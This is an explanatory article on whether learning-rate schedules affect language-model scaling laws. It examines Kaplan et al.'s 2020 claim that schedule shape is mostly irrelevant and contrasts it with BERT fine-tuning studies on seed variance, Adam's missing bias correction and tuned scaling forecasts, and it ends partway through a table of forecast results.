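# Whether learning-rate schedules matter for language-model scaling: the 2020 claim, its tests in pretraining, and the contrast with fine-tuning

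## Learning rates, schedules and scaling laws: what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters repeatedly until the network predicts text well, and the learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. A learning-rate schedule specifies the learning rate at every step of a training run. The rate typically rises from near zero to a peak, then falls before the end of the run.

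*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) states that the choice of learning-rate schedule is "mostly irrelevant" in pretraining, provided that a few conditions hold. Researchers who fine-tune models have reported results that vary considerably with the learning rate. Whether these findings conflict depends on what "schedule" and "matter" mean in each case.

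### What happens in a training step

At each training step, the model predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a batch of text. The training program measures the error and computes the gradient, which is how fast the error would rise if each parameter increased. It then subtracts from each parameter its gradient times the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a gradient of 2, a parameter drops by 0.0006.

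A one-parameter example shows how a learning rate can be too low or too high. Suppose the error is ½λx², a bowl-shaped function of the parameter x, where λ measures how steeply the bowl curves. The gradient is λx, so one step at learning rate η turns x into (1 − ηλ)x. With λ = 10, a learning rate of 0.1 takes x to the minimum in one step. At 0.0001, each step covers only 0.1 percent of the remaining distance, so after 1,000 steps x still has 37 percent of the way to go and the run is wasted. At 0.21, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves x 10 percent farther from it on the other side, so the run diverges, and after 50 steps x is 117 times as far from the minimum as when it started.

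The threshold between settling and diverging is η = 2/λ. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2024) uses the same threshold for real networks trained by plain gradient descent, taking λ as the curvature in the steepest direction. In a real network, unlike the bowl, a rate slightly over the threshold can move the parameters into a flatter region, where training recovers. The steep directions limit how large the rate can be, but a network also has nearly flat directions, where a small rate makes almost no progress.

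Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that parameters with large and small gradients move by similar amounts. Adam then multiplies the result by the learning rate, which developers still have to choose.

### Peak and shape

Naganuma, Agarwala and colleagues (2026), in *What do near-optimal learning rate schedules look like?*, write a schedule as a product:

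s(t) = α · φ(t/T)

Here t is the current step and T is the training horizon, the number of steps planned for the run. The peak learning rate is α. The shape φ takes values between 0 and 1 and describes how the rate rises and falls during training. Doubling α doubles the learning rate at every step without changing the shape.

Most of the literature uses one of four schedule shapes. Each starts with a warmup over the first W steps, where φ = t/W. After that, the constant schedule stays at its peak, the linear schedule falls in a straight line, and the cosine schedule falls along half a cosine wave. Warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, holds the peak until some late step S and then drops quickly. *WSM* (2025), a paper on replacing decay by averaging saved copies of a model, gives the cosine and WSD formulas in this form but does not specify the shape of WSD's final drop, so this section uses a straight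 line. The table uses an example run of 10,000 steps with a peak of 0.0003, a warmup of 500 steps and, for WSD, a decay that begins at step 9,000.

| Schedule | Shape φ after warmup | Step 0 | Step 500 | Step 5,000 | Step 9,500 | Step 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| Linear | (T − t)/(T − W) | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.000158 | 0.000016 | 0 |
| Cosine | ½[1 + cos(π(t − W)/(T − W))] | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.000162 | 0.000002 | 0 |
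| WSD | 1 until S, then (T − t)/(T − S) | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00015 | 0 |

The linear and cosine schedules nearly coincide at the halfway mark but differ near the end, where the cosine flattens out. Summed over all 10,000 steps, the learning rates total about 1.5 for each of these schedules and about 2.8 for WSD. Two runs with the same peak can therefore differ almost twofold in their average learning rate, so comparing shapes at one shared peak is partly a comparison of learning rates. Naganuma and colleagues avoided this by searching for the best peak separately for every shape they tried.

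Actual recipes vary the details. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model from the chipmaker AMD trained with WSD, using a peak learning rate of 0.0004 and a floor of a tenth of that instead of zero. Warmup took 2,000 of roughly 420,000 steps, less than half a percent of the run.

The cosine formula depends on the horizon T, so engineers have to choose the length of a run before it starts. Continuing the run after the cosine has ended produces a worse model than training with a cosine of the right length, according to *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* (2025). With WSD, engineers can postpone the choice, because they can keep a run going at the constant rate, copy the model at any point, and decay the learning rate as they train the copy.

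### Why the rate rises first and falls last

A new network starts from random numbers, often in a steep part of the error surface. In *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025) trained language models of 70 million, 160 million and 410 million parameters at a small constant learning rate. They found that for much of early training, the estimated curvature fell roughly linearly with the error. Since the highest safe rate is inversely proportional to curvature, a rate that would ruin the run at step 1 can be harmless later. Warmup keeps the rate low until then. Kalra and Barkeshli found that warmup helps overwhelmingly by allowing the network to tolerate a higher peak rate, and that lengthening the warmup at a given peak added little. With Adam, the relevant curvature is what remains after the optimizer's rescaling, and they found that this also usually starts high.

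Decaying the learning rate reduces the error caused by gradient noise. Each batch is a small random sample of text, so its gradient points only roughly in the right direction. Near the bottom of the bowl, these errors keep pushing the parameter away from the minimum. In the toy case, if the gradient noise has variance σ², the excess error settles at about ησ²/4 for small η, so cutting the learning rate tenfold cuts the excess tenfold.

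A low rate throughout training would make progress slow along the flat directions of the error surface. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares that surface to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. A high rate carries the model quickly downstream while it bounces between the hillsides, and the final decay lets it settle near the water. The paper offers this picture as a conjecture, but it fits the error curve of WSD runs, which stays high while the rate is constant and drops sharply during the decay. The error measured halfway through a run is therefore higher than it would be if the rate had already come down.

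### Loss, scaling laws and forecasts

The error in question is the loss, measured in nats. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a text. A model that gave equal probability to each of the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of 10.8 nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5 percent (as a geometric average), and 2 nats to about 14 percent. Lowering the loss by 0.05 nats multiplies that probability by about 1.05.

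Loss falls with scale in a regular way, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity. For models limited only by their number of parameters N, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Each doubling of N multiplies the loss by 0.95. The formula gives 3.37 nats at 10 million parameters, 2.83 at 100 million and 1.99 at 10 billion. These points lie on a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so a forecaster can train a handful of small models, draw a line through their losses, and read off the predicted loss of a model a hundred times larger before training it.

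Later work mostly uses a form with separate terms for parameters and for training tokens D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the part of the loss that scaling cannot remove, and the other constants come from fitting. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the formula also yields the compute-optimal split, the balance of model size and data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted this formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested its forecasts on a model with 268 million. Any such forecast assumes that the small models were trained about as well, for their size, as the large one will be.

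### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Scaling laws of this kind describe pretraining, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns from a very large general collection of text. Fine-tuning comes later, is much shorter, and trains the model on a chosen task or on examples of following instructions.

Pretraining uses about a hundred times as much data as the training that follows it, or more. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the main pretraining of the open model Olmo 3 7B at 5.93 trillion tokens and everything after the base model, including reinforcement learning, at 45 billion. For SmolLM3, another open model, the figures are 8 trillion and 37.5 billion. Academic fine-tuning experiments use far less data. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) stopped each fine-tuning run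 after at most 10 million tokens.

Pretraining typically uses most of its text once or a few times. Fine-tuning often deliberately repeats a small dataset. Instella-MoE and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) made two passes over theirs, and the model in *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) made three. That model's shorter fine-tuning run took about 5,600 steps.

Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already works, rather than from random numbers, so large steps can damage what the model has learned. Recipes therefore usually lower the peak learning rate, to a quarter of the pretraining value for Instella-MoE and a tenth for Mellum2. Researchers also tend to judge fine-tuning by task scores, such as the share of math problems a model solves, whereas in pretraining they mostly track the loss on unseen text. There is no simple way to convert a small change in loss into a change in test score, or the reverse.

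### What "matters" can mean

In the narrowest sense, schedules matter if training the same model on the same data under two different schedules gives final losses that differ by more than the run-to-run noise. The answer can depend on whether the schedules differ in shape, in peak learning rate, or in both. The 2020 claim was chiefly about shape, under conditions that rule out very low learning rates. Many of the fine-tuning results are about the size of the learning rate, so they and the 2020 claim can both be true.

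A schedule can also matter by changing the fitted scaling law, though not every change in loss makes the law's forecasts wrong. Suppose a poor schedule raises every model's loss by 3 percent. The fitted line shifts up but keeps its slope, and the forecast for 10 billion parameters under Kaplan and colleagues' formula moves from 1.99 nats to 2.05, which is correct for anyone who keeps using that schedule. Now suppose the schedule raises the loss of a 10-million-parameter run by 3 percent but doesn't affect a 100-million-parameter run. A line through those two points is too steep and predicts 1.88 nats at 10 billion, so an error of a tenth of a nat in the smallest run makes the forecast too optimistic. The effect on the slope depends on whether the schedule's percentage penalty changes with scale. Lourie and colleagues found that decaying the learning rate cut the squared error of their law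 on the larger test model by 98 percent, though the law was recognizable without it.

The pretraining schedule may also affect how the model performs after fine-tuning, even when it gives no advantage in pretraining loss. Watts and colleagues found that one decay length gave the lowest pretraining loss, but a different one best let a model learn a new task without forgetting old ones.

All of these comparisons need a measure of sensitivity, which is how much the result worsens when a hyperparameter misses its best value by a given factor. A hyperparameter is a setting that people choose before training, such as the learning rate, the batch size or the number of passes over the data. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) measure sensitivity to the peak learning rate in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*. They train a model at seven peaks from 0.0003 to 0.3,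 subtract the best final loss from each run's final loss, and average the differences. A run that diverges counts as if it had ended at its starting loss.

That cap strongly affects the sensitivity figure. Suppose six of the runs end within half a nat of the best one, with a combined excess loss of 0.75 nats, and the seventh diverges and ends 7.4 nats above the best. The sensitivity is 1.16, nearly all of it from one failed run at an extreme learning rate that a careful engineer might never try. A narrower range of rates would have given a much smaller figure for the same model.

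Lourie and colleagues instead draw many combinations of hyperparameters at random and measure the share that end close to the best loss. A model can look sensitive on one measure and not on the other, since the earlier measure varies a single setting over a thousandfold range and theirs varies several together. A statement that one model, or one stage of training, is "more sensitive" than another means little without the setting, the range and the unit of the result.

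## January 2020: what Kaplan et al. tested and what they concluded

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how a language model's loss depends on its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. They trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting the embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers). Learning-rate schedules were a side issue that they covered in a short appendix.

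### One schedule for almost every run

Nearly all the runs behind the scaling laws used the same schedule shape. The learning rate rose linearly for 3,000 steps, then followed a cosine down to zero at step 250,000. Each step used 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 524,288 tokens, so a full run processed 131 billion tokens. The training text held about 22 billion tokens, so a full run went through it almost six times. Kaplan and colleagues used the Adam optimizer except for models above a billion parameters, where memory ran short and they switched to Adafactor, which uses less.

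The learning rate averages half its peak during both the warmup and the cosine decay, so the learning rates in a default run sum to 125,000 times the peak. For a model with 3 million parameters, the group's rule of thumb gives a peak of 0.00116, so the sum is about 145.

### The test on a small model

Kaplan and colleagues trained a 3-million-parameter model under many schedules, including cosine decay, linear decay and others that fell faster or slower, and compared the test losses. The differences looked to them like statistical noise of about 0.05 nats. They concluded that the choice of schedule is "mostly irrelevant" as long as the summed learning rate is large enough and the schedule has a warmup and a final decay to nearly zero.

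The learning rate in the plotted runs does not decay to zero. Kaplan and colleagues left out the final decay because they had found that it tends to give a fixed improvement near the end of training. If that improvement is the same for every schedule, leaving it out doesn't change how the schedules rank. But the plotted runs then don't meet the conclusion's condition that the schedule include a final decay, so the evidence for that condition must come from other runs. The paper doesn't give the size of the improvement, but it does show that the authors thought at least one feature of the schedule, the final decay, lowers the loss.

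### How much the conditions exclude

The table shows how the conditions apply to six schedules, each planned for 250,000 steps with a 3,000-step warmup. Summed learning rates are given as multiples of the peak rate.

| Schedule after warmup | Summed rate | Does the claim cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine to zero | 125,000 | Yes |
| Linear to zero | 125,000 | Yes |
| WSD, decaying over the last 10 percent | 236,000 | Yes |
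| Constant | 248,500 | No, it never decays |
| Cosine, stopped at step 100,000 | 87,000 | No, the rate is still 67 percent of its peak |
| Halving every 10,000 steps | 16,000 | Probably not, the sum is an eighth of the cosine's |

The last answer has to stay at "probably" because the text sets no threshold for a large enough sum. The sum also mixes several choices together. Engineers can raise it with a higher peak, a longer run or a slower decay, so the condition covers the peak learning rate and the training horizon as well as the shape. It ignores timing: the same total counts equally whether most of it comes early or late. (Between 2024 and 2026, researchers developed formulas that predict the loss from the whole schedule and give the sum a more exact role.)

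The 2020 claim covers only the shape of the learning-rate curve between a sufficiently high peak and a near-zero end. It is still useful, because it means an engineer need not worry much about choosing between cosine and linear decay. It does not support skipping warmup, stopping a cosine schedule early, or choosing a learning rate carelessly.

In one small experiment in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), decaying the learning rate to a tenth of its peak worked as well as decaying it to nearly zero. Cosine schedules ending at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of the peak gave losses of 3.444, 3.442 and 3.440 nats, respectively.

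Later in 2020, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues extended the work to images, video and mathematics in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They treated the exact shape of the schedule as unimportant, keeping the 3,000-step warmup but replacing the cosine decay with a linear decay to a tenth of the peak learning rate.

People who repeat the claim tend to leave out its conditions. The 2025 survey *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* cites it as a finding that final performance is insensitive to schedule shape given a sufficient learning-rate budget, and contrasts it with later reports of significant differences between decay types. The survey keeps the condition on the summed learning rate but omits the warmup and the final decay. This omission could explain some of the apparent conflict, because a comparison that includes a constant schedule doesn't test what Kaplan and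 colleagues claimed.

### What 0.05 nats could hide

Whether 0.05 nats is a small amount depends on what it would cost to gain it some other way. The group's own scaling laws give an estimate. Their formula for loss as a function of parameters puts a 3-million-parameter model at

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / 3 × 10⁶)^0.076 ≈ 3.7 nats

so 0.05 nats is about 1.4 percent of the loss. They also found that, with compute-optimal training, the loss falls as compute to the power 0.050. The exponent is tiny, so a small change in loss corresponds to a large change in compute. To lower the loss by a factor of 1.0135, compute has to grow by

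1.0135^(1/0.050) = 1.0135²⁰ ≈ 1.31

A schedule could therefore have lowered the loss as much as about 30 percent more compute would, without the gain being distinguishable from noise. This conversion from loss to compute assumes optimally sized models, and a 3-million-parameter model trained on 131 billion tokens is far from optimally sized. The figure is useful for judging how much a 0.05-nat improvement matters when planning a training run, but it doesn't estimate how much more compute that particular model would need to improve by the same amount.

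The same difference in loss, measured in nats, corresponds to a larger percentage increase in compute as models grow. Kaplan and colleagues thought the variation between random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices such as its starting parameters, was roughly constant in nats across model sizes. Their formula gives a loss of 2.4 nats at 1 billion parameters, where a difference of 0.05 nats is 2.1 percent of the loss and corresponds to about 50 percent more compute.

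The noise estimate is also somewhat circular. Kaplan and colleagues judged that the differences among schedules were noise, then used those differences to make a rough estimate of the variation between training runs, 0.05 nats. Elsewhere in the paper they put the variation between random seeds at roughly 0.02 nats. They don't say whether either number is a standard deviation or a range, so we can't simply subtract the smaller from the larger. Still, if seeds alone account for only 0.02, part of the 0.05 may have been a real effect of the schedules.

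More recent experiments have much less noise. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Liu, Zheng and colleagues retrained a 124-million-parameter model, changing only the seed. The loss curves differed by 0.011 nats on average when the seed controlled the starting parameters and by 0.016 when it controlled the order of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of 0.008 in the final loss of a 300-million-parameter model, estimated from five runs. Liu and colleagues say that studies of optimizers now routinely treat differences of about 0.01 nats as meaningful.

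The 2020 experiment had little chance of detecting a difference that small. If two schedules truly differ by 0.01 nats and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.05, a researcher would need about 200 runs of each schedule for the measured gap to be twice its standard error. With a standard deviation of 0.008, about five would be enough. Kaplan and colleagues warned that anyone testing for an improvement smaller than 0.05 would have to average multiple runs.

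Kaplan et al. could reasonably tolerate noise of 0.05 nats when fitting a scaling trend. By their formula, loss falls by 1.3 nats between 3 million and 1 billion parameters, which is 26 times the noise. Variation that small barely affects the fitted line, provided that it is random. An engineer planning a single large run on a fixed budget has more reason to care about a 1 or 2 percent difference in loss.

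### A learning rate for each model size

The group did not consider the peak learning rate irrelevant. Larger models needed a smaller one to keep from diverging, while smaller models could tolerate more. For most runs, Kaplan and colleagues set it with a rule of thumb, where N is the number of parameters:

LR(N) ≈ 0.003239 − 0.0001395 log N

The logarithm must be the natural one, because the rule then gives 0.00115 for 3,145,728 parameters, the value Henighan and colleagues list for a model of exactly that size. The rule gives 0.00116 at 3 million parameters and 0.00035 at 1 billion, so a model over 300 times larger gets a learning rate about a third as high.

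Every tenfold increase in N lowers the learning rate by 0.00032. This is a modest reduction for small models, but between 1 billion and 10 billion parameters it cuts the rate by 92 percent, to 0.00003. The formula gives a rate of zero at about 12 billion parameters, where the model would learn nothing. Above that size the rate is negative, and each step would push the parameters in the direction that increases the error. Kaplan and colleagues noted that the formula breaks down above 10 billion parameters, but they did not need it there because their largest model had 1.5 billion.

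The next project, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), did go that far. It introduced GPT-3 and a family of smaller models, and it shares several authors with Kaplan et al. The models' learning rates depart from the rule well before the rule reaches zero.

| Parameters | Rule of thumb | Rate used for the GPT-3 family |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.00031 | 0.00020 |
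| 6.7 billion | 0.00008 | 0.00012 |
| 13 billion | −0.00001 | 0.00010 |
| 175 billion | −0.00037 | 0.00006 |

A power law avoids the problem because it shrinks the rate by a constant factor instead of a constant amount, so the rate never reaches zero. Henighan and colleagues used one for their image, video and mathematics models. Their rates halve with every sixteenfold increase in size, from 0.000565 at 6.3 million parameters to 0.000119 at 3.2 billion.

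Kaplan and colleagues expected that their learning-rate formula could be improved. They suspected that the best rate also depends on the network's width, probably because of the scale of the random starting parameters. They listed that scale and the optimizer's momentum (how long past gradients influence its running averages) among the settings that could affect scaling and that they might have failed to tune.

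### "At convergence"

In the main text, Kaplan and colleagues make a narrower claim about schedules than in the appendix, writing that "results at convergence were largely independent of learning rate schedule." A model is at convergence when further training hardly lowers its loss. The small model in the experiment would have been very close to convergence if it trained for the default 250,000 steps, since the group's own fits put the efficient amount of text for a model of its size at only a few billion tokens.

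Another of their formulas shows why this restriction is important. It splits the loss into a part that depends on model size and a part that more training can remove:

L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

Here S is the number of training steps, adjusted for batch size. For a 3-million-parameter model, the default 250,000 steps count as about 143,000 adjusted steps, which makes the second term 0.04 nats. A schedule that wasted half the steps would raise that term to 0.07 nats, and noise of 0.05 nats would hide the 0.03-nat increase.

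The same waste would be obvious in a shorter run. To use compute efficiently, Kaplan and colleagues advised training larger models and stopping when the loss is still about 10 percent above its converged value. For the 3-million-parameter model, that leaves 0.37 nats in the second term. Wasting half the steps then adds another 0.26 nats to the loss, five times the noise. Treating a bad schedule as a loss of steps is crude, and the formula comes from runs with the default schedule, but the difference between the two cases is large enough to hold even if these estimates are well off. The group therefore tested schedules where they were least likely to make a difference, and recommended stopping training at a point where they could matter much more.

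Naganuma and colleagues argue that, with enough steps, most reasonable schedules reach a similar minimum loss and the differences between schedule shapes disappear. In their later search for good schedules, they therefore limited their 8-million-parameter language model to 1,600 steps, enough for clear progress but too few for most runs to level off.

The most important caveat in the 2020 paper is that the best learning rate depends on the target loss. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that training close to convergence may require a lower rate to avoid divergence, while a short run may be able to use a higher one. They had not tried higher rates for runs that stopped before convergence. *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizon* (2024) found that the best rate falls steadily as training gets longer, which suggests that rates chosen for 250,000 steps were too low for much shorter runs.

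The shape of the schedule raises a similar difficulty. To learn how loss depends on training time, the group fitted their formula to losses from every step after the warmup, including steps when most of the cosine decay was still to come. At step 50,000 of a default run, for example, the learning rate is still 91 percent of its peak. A cosine planned for 50,000 steps would have finished by then, probably at a lower loss. The group used these mid-run losses in estimating that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, a figure that other researchers disputed from 2022 on, partly because of the schedule.

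## 2020 to 2022: fine-tuning results that depended on hyperparameters

While Kaplan and colleagues were finding that the schedule made little difference in pretraining, researchers who fine-tuned models often got different results when they repeated an experiment. Most of them worked with BERT, a model Google released in 2018 that learns by filling in words hidden from a passage. BERT-Base has 110 million parameters and BERT-Large has 340 million, both small by current standards. To use BERT for a task such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, a researcher adds a small output layer with random starting values, then fine-tunes the whole model on labeled examples.

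In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) recommended trying batch sizes of 16 and 32, learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005, and two to four passes over the data. They noticed that datasets with over 100,000 examples were "far less sensitive to hyperparameter choice" than small ones. BERT-Large was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they fine-tuned it several times with different seeds and kept the best model.

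### One recipe, 2,100 runs

In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) measured how much the random seed affected the results. They fine-tuned BERT-Large 2,100 times on four tasks from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. The model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another (RTE, 2,500 training examples), whether two sentences are paraphrases (MRPC, 3,700), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA, 8,600), and whether a line from a movie review is positive or negative (SST, 67,000).

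Every run used a learning rate of 0.00002, batches of 16 and three passes over the data, and only two random seeds varied between runs. One set the starting values of the output layer, which holds 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters, and the other determined the order of the training examples. The group ran all 625 combinations of 25 output-layer seeds and 25 data-order seeds on each small task, and 225 combinations on SST.

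On a scale where a perfect score is 100, the standard deviation across runs was 6.9 points on RTE, 6.1 on MRPC and 10.1 on CoLA, but only 0.3 on SST. Part of the spread on the small tasks came from failed runs, which were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Holding either seed fixed barely narrowed the spread (to 6.6 or 6.7 points on RTE), so neither seed alone determined how a run turned out.

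The best of the 625 RTE runs scored 77.3, while published results for the same model were around 70. Some of that gain is probably luck, because the runs were scored on only 277 held-out examples, each worth 0.36 points.

Failed runs were often recognizable early, so Dodge and colleagues suggested starting many runs and dropping the worst. Starting t runs, pausing after a fraction f of the training and finishing only the best p takes as much compute as tf + p(1 − f) full runs. With enough compute for 20 full runs on MRPC, the best plan they found was to start 41, pause at 30 percent and finish 11. This gave small but fairly consistent improvements over finishing every run. Dropping runs early reduces the compute spent on failures but doesn't explain them. Because the hyperparameters never varied, the experiment couldn't show which setting caused the failures.

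### A missing correction in the optimizer

Two groups independently found a cause in June 2020. Adam's running averages of the gradient and squared gradient start at zero, so they are too small early in training. The standard version of Adam corrects for this, but the fine-tuning code released with BERT left the correction out, and several popular libraries copied the omission.

The average of the squared gradients fills up much more slowly than the average of the gradients. Since Adam divides by the square root of the slower one, uncorrected steps are too large. With the usual settings, the step at time t is too large by a factor of

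(1 − 0.9^t) / √(1 − 0.999^t)

This factor starts at 3.2, climbs to 6.6 around step 12, and falls to 1.3 by step 1,000 and to almost exactly 1 by step 10,000. BERT's pretraining took a million steps, so the error would have affected only a tiny part of it. Fine-tuning on RTE with batches of 32 takes about 234 steps, and the factor stays above 2 throughout. The table shows its effect on a schedule with a peak of 0.00002, a warmup over the first tenth of the run and a linear decay to zero. Learning rates are in millionths.

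| Step | Rate set by the schedule | Factor | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 23 (end of warmup) | 20 | 6.0 | 121 |
| 100 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 41 |
| 200 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 7.6 |

In effect, researchers were using a different schedule from the one they had chosen, with a peak six times as high.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, tested BERT-Large with and without the correction, using 50 seeds on each of four small datasets. Without it, 48 percent of the RTE runs scored below 55 percent, close to chance. Restoring it greatly reduced the variation between runs. On the full MNLI dataset, with its 392,000 examples, the correction made no difference, as the formula would suggest. They also found that when the best run is picked from more and more runs, its expected score on separate test data eventually falls, because the selection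 overfits the validation set.

Training for longer also helped, even with the correction. Zhang and colleagues cut eight datasets down to 1,000 examples each, so that the usual three passes took only 96 steps, then tried runs of 200 to 3,200 steps. On the reduced MNLI, the average score rose from 52.2 to 67.5 and the standard deviation fell from 4.2 to 1.1. Longer training didn't improve results on the full MRPC and CoLA datasets. Because the learning-rate schedule stretches with the run, longer runs also had a longer warmup and a larger summed learning rate. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of extra steps from that of a different schedule.

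Some fine-tuning problems had causes other than the learning rate. Resetting the top few of BERT-Large's 24 layers to random values before fine-tuning raised the average RTE score from 69.5 to 72.6. The group suspected that those layers were too specialized for BERT's pretraining task.

### Runs that never started learning

In *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), the other group, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, tested two popular explanations for the failures. One was catastrophic forgetting, in which learning a new task erases what a model learned before. The failed models had become worse at filling in hidden words, but their training loss on RTE stayed near 0.69 nats, the loss from giving each of two answers a probability of one half. They hadn't learned the new task, so the forgetting looked more like a result of the failure than its cause.

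Vanishing gradients seem to have caused the failures. Training computes gradients from the output layer backward, and in the failed runs they had almost vanished by the lower layers, so only the top layers kept changing much. In a successful run, the gradients also started small but then grew to nearly 100 times the size of those in a failed run.

Mosbach and colleagues tested the second explanation, that fine-tuning on small datasets is inherently unstable, and attributed the instability instead to the reduced number of training steps, which "changes the effective learning rate schedule." They fine-tuned BERT-Large on 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, using 25 seeds. Training for three passes over these examples produced many more failed runs than training on the full datasets. Training for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken produced only one failed run across all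 three. Accuracy was still lower because there was less data, but stability mostly returned.

To fix this, they restored Adam's bias correction and trained for 20 passes over the data instead of three. They kept the peak learning rate of 0.00002, the warmup over the first tenth of the run, and the linear decay to zero. On RTE, the extra passes lengthened the run from about 470 steps to about 3,100.

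| Task | Old recipe: mean (standard deviation) | New recipe: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| RTE | 50.9 (4.5) | 67.3 (2.7) |
| MRPC | 84.0 (3.9) | 90.3 (0.8) |
| CoLA | 45.6 (25.6) | 62.1 (1.8) |

On RTE, the old recipe's average was below 53 percent, which is the score from always giving the more common answer. Its standard deviation was fairly low partly because so many runs failed, so a low standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean a recipe is good.

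The two groups' fixes overlap. With the correction, BERT-Large could tolerate higher learning rates and do well in three passes. Without it, Mosbach and colleagues found that a lower rate and a longer run also made fine-tuning much more stable. They saw no instability in BERT-Base, so here the larger model was the more fragile one. (Later sections take up whether larger models are generally less sensitive, and how current large models respond to fine-tuning.)

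### Tuning at one size, forecasting another

A training run that does worse than it should is harder to notice than one that fails, and it can distort a scaling law. Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) looked at this problem in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope* by asking whether small models could be used to predict how well a larger one would do after fine-tuning.

They pretrained BERT-like models on Wikipedia and used eight of them, with 12,288 to 6.3 million parameters (not counting embeddings), to forecast the performance of a model with BERT-Base's design, which has 85 million parameters by the same count. They fine-tuned each model on nine language-understanding tasks, with five seeds per task, and fitted a power law to the error (one minus the score).

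In preliminary experiments, the group varied the batch size, learning rate, number of passes, warmup, schedule shape, and two methods of limiting overfitting, dropout and weight decay. They found that they could get the best results by tuning only the learning rate and the number of passes, with everything else fixed, including a batch size of 64 and a constant learning rate after warmup. They then tuned these two for every combination of model and task, and compared the resulting fits with fits from models that all used BERT-Base's hyperparameters.

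In the table, R² measures how closely the points follow the fitted line, where 1 is a perfect fit. The slope, shown with its 95 percent interval, is the exponent of the power law.

| Task | R², BERT-Base's settings | R², tuned at each size | Slope, BERT-Base's settings | Slope, tuned at each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 (find the answer in a passage) | 0.830 | 0.998 | −0.30 ± 0.07 | −0.22 ± 0.01 |
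| MNLI (does one sentence follow from or contradict another?) | 0.933 | 0.971 | −0.10 ± 0.03 | −0.07 ± 0.02 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.867 | 0.965 | −0.18 ± 0.08 | −0.14 ± 0.05 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 0.960 | 0.951 | −0.11 ± 0.02 | −0.10 ± 0.02 |
| RACE (multiple-choice reading test) | 0.949 | 0.916 | −0.06 ± 0.01 | −0.06 ± 0.02 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | 0.735 | 0.845 | −0.05 ± 0.02 | −0.03 ± 0.01 |
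| SQuAD 2.0 (some questions have no answer) | 0.765 | 0.797 | −0.08 ± 0.04 | −0.08 ± 0.03 |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 0.740 | 0.763 | −0.07 ± 0.03 | −0.06 ± 0.03 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.838 | 0.749 | −0.03 ± 0.01 | −0.03 ± 0.01 |

With BERT-Base's settings, the slope was steeper than with tuned ones on six tasks and equal on the other three. The difference is clear only on SQuAD 1.1, where the two intervals barely touch; on the other tasks they overlap substantially. Tuning improved the fit on six tasks and worsened it on SST-2, RACE and BoolQ.

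The slope becomes too steep because settings chosen for a large model don't suit small ones. Ivgi and colleagues observed that smaller models needed more passes in fine-tuning, so the right number for BERT-Base can leave a tiny model undertrained. The small models' extra error steepens the fitted line and makes the forecast too optimistic.

SQuAD 1.1 shows how much this could affect a forecast. The tuned line predicts an error of about 0.19 at 6.3 million parameters. At BERT-Base's size, it predicts 0.107, while a line through the same starting point with the untuned slope of −0.30 would predict 0.087. The actual error was 0.120. At a billion parameters, the gap would be proportionally larger, with the steeper line predicting 0.042 and the tuned one 0.062.

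### How good the tuned forecasts were

Even with tuning, the forecasts for BERT-Base were good on some tasks and poor on others.

| Task | Predicted score | Actual score | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | 0.893 | 0.880 | 1.4% |
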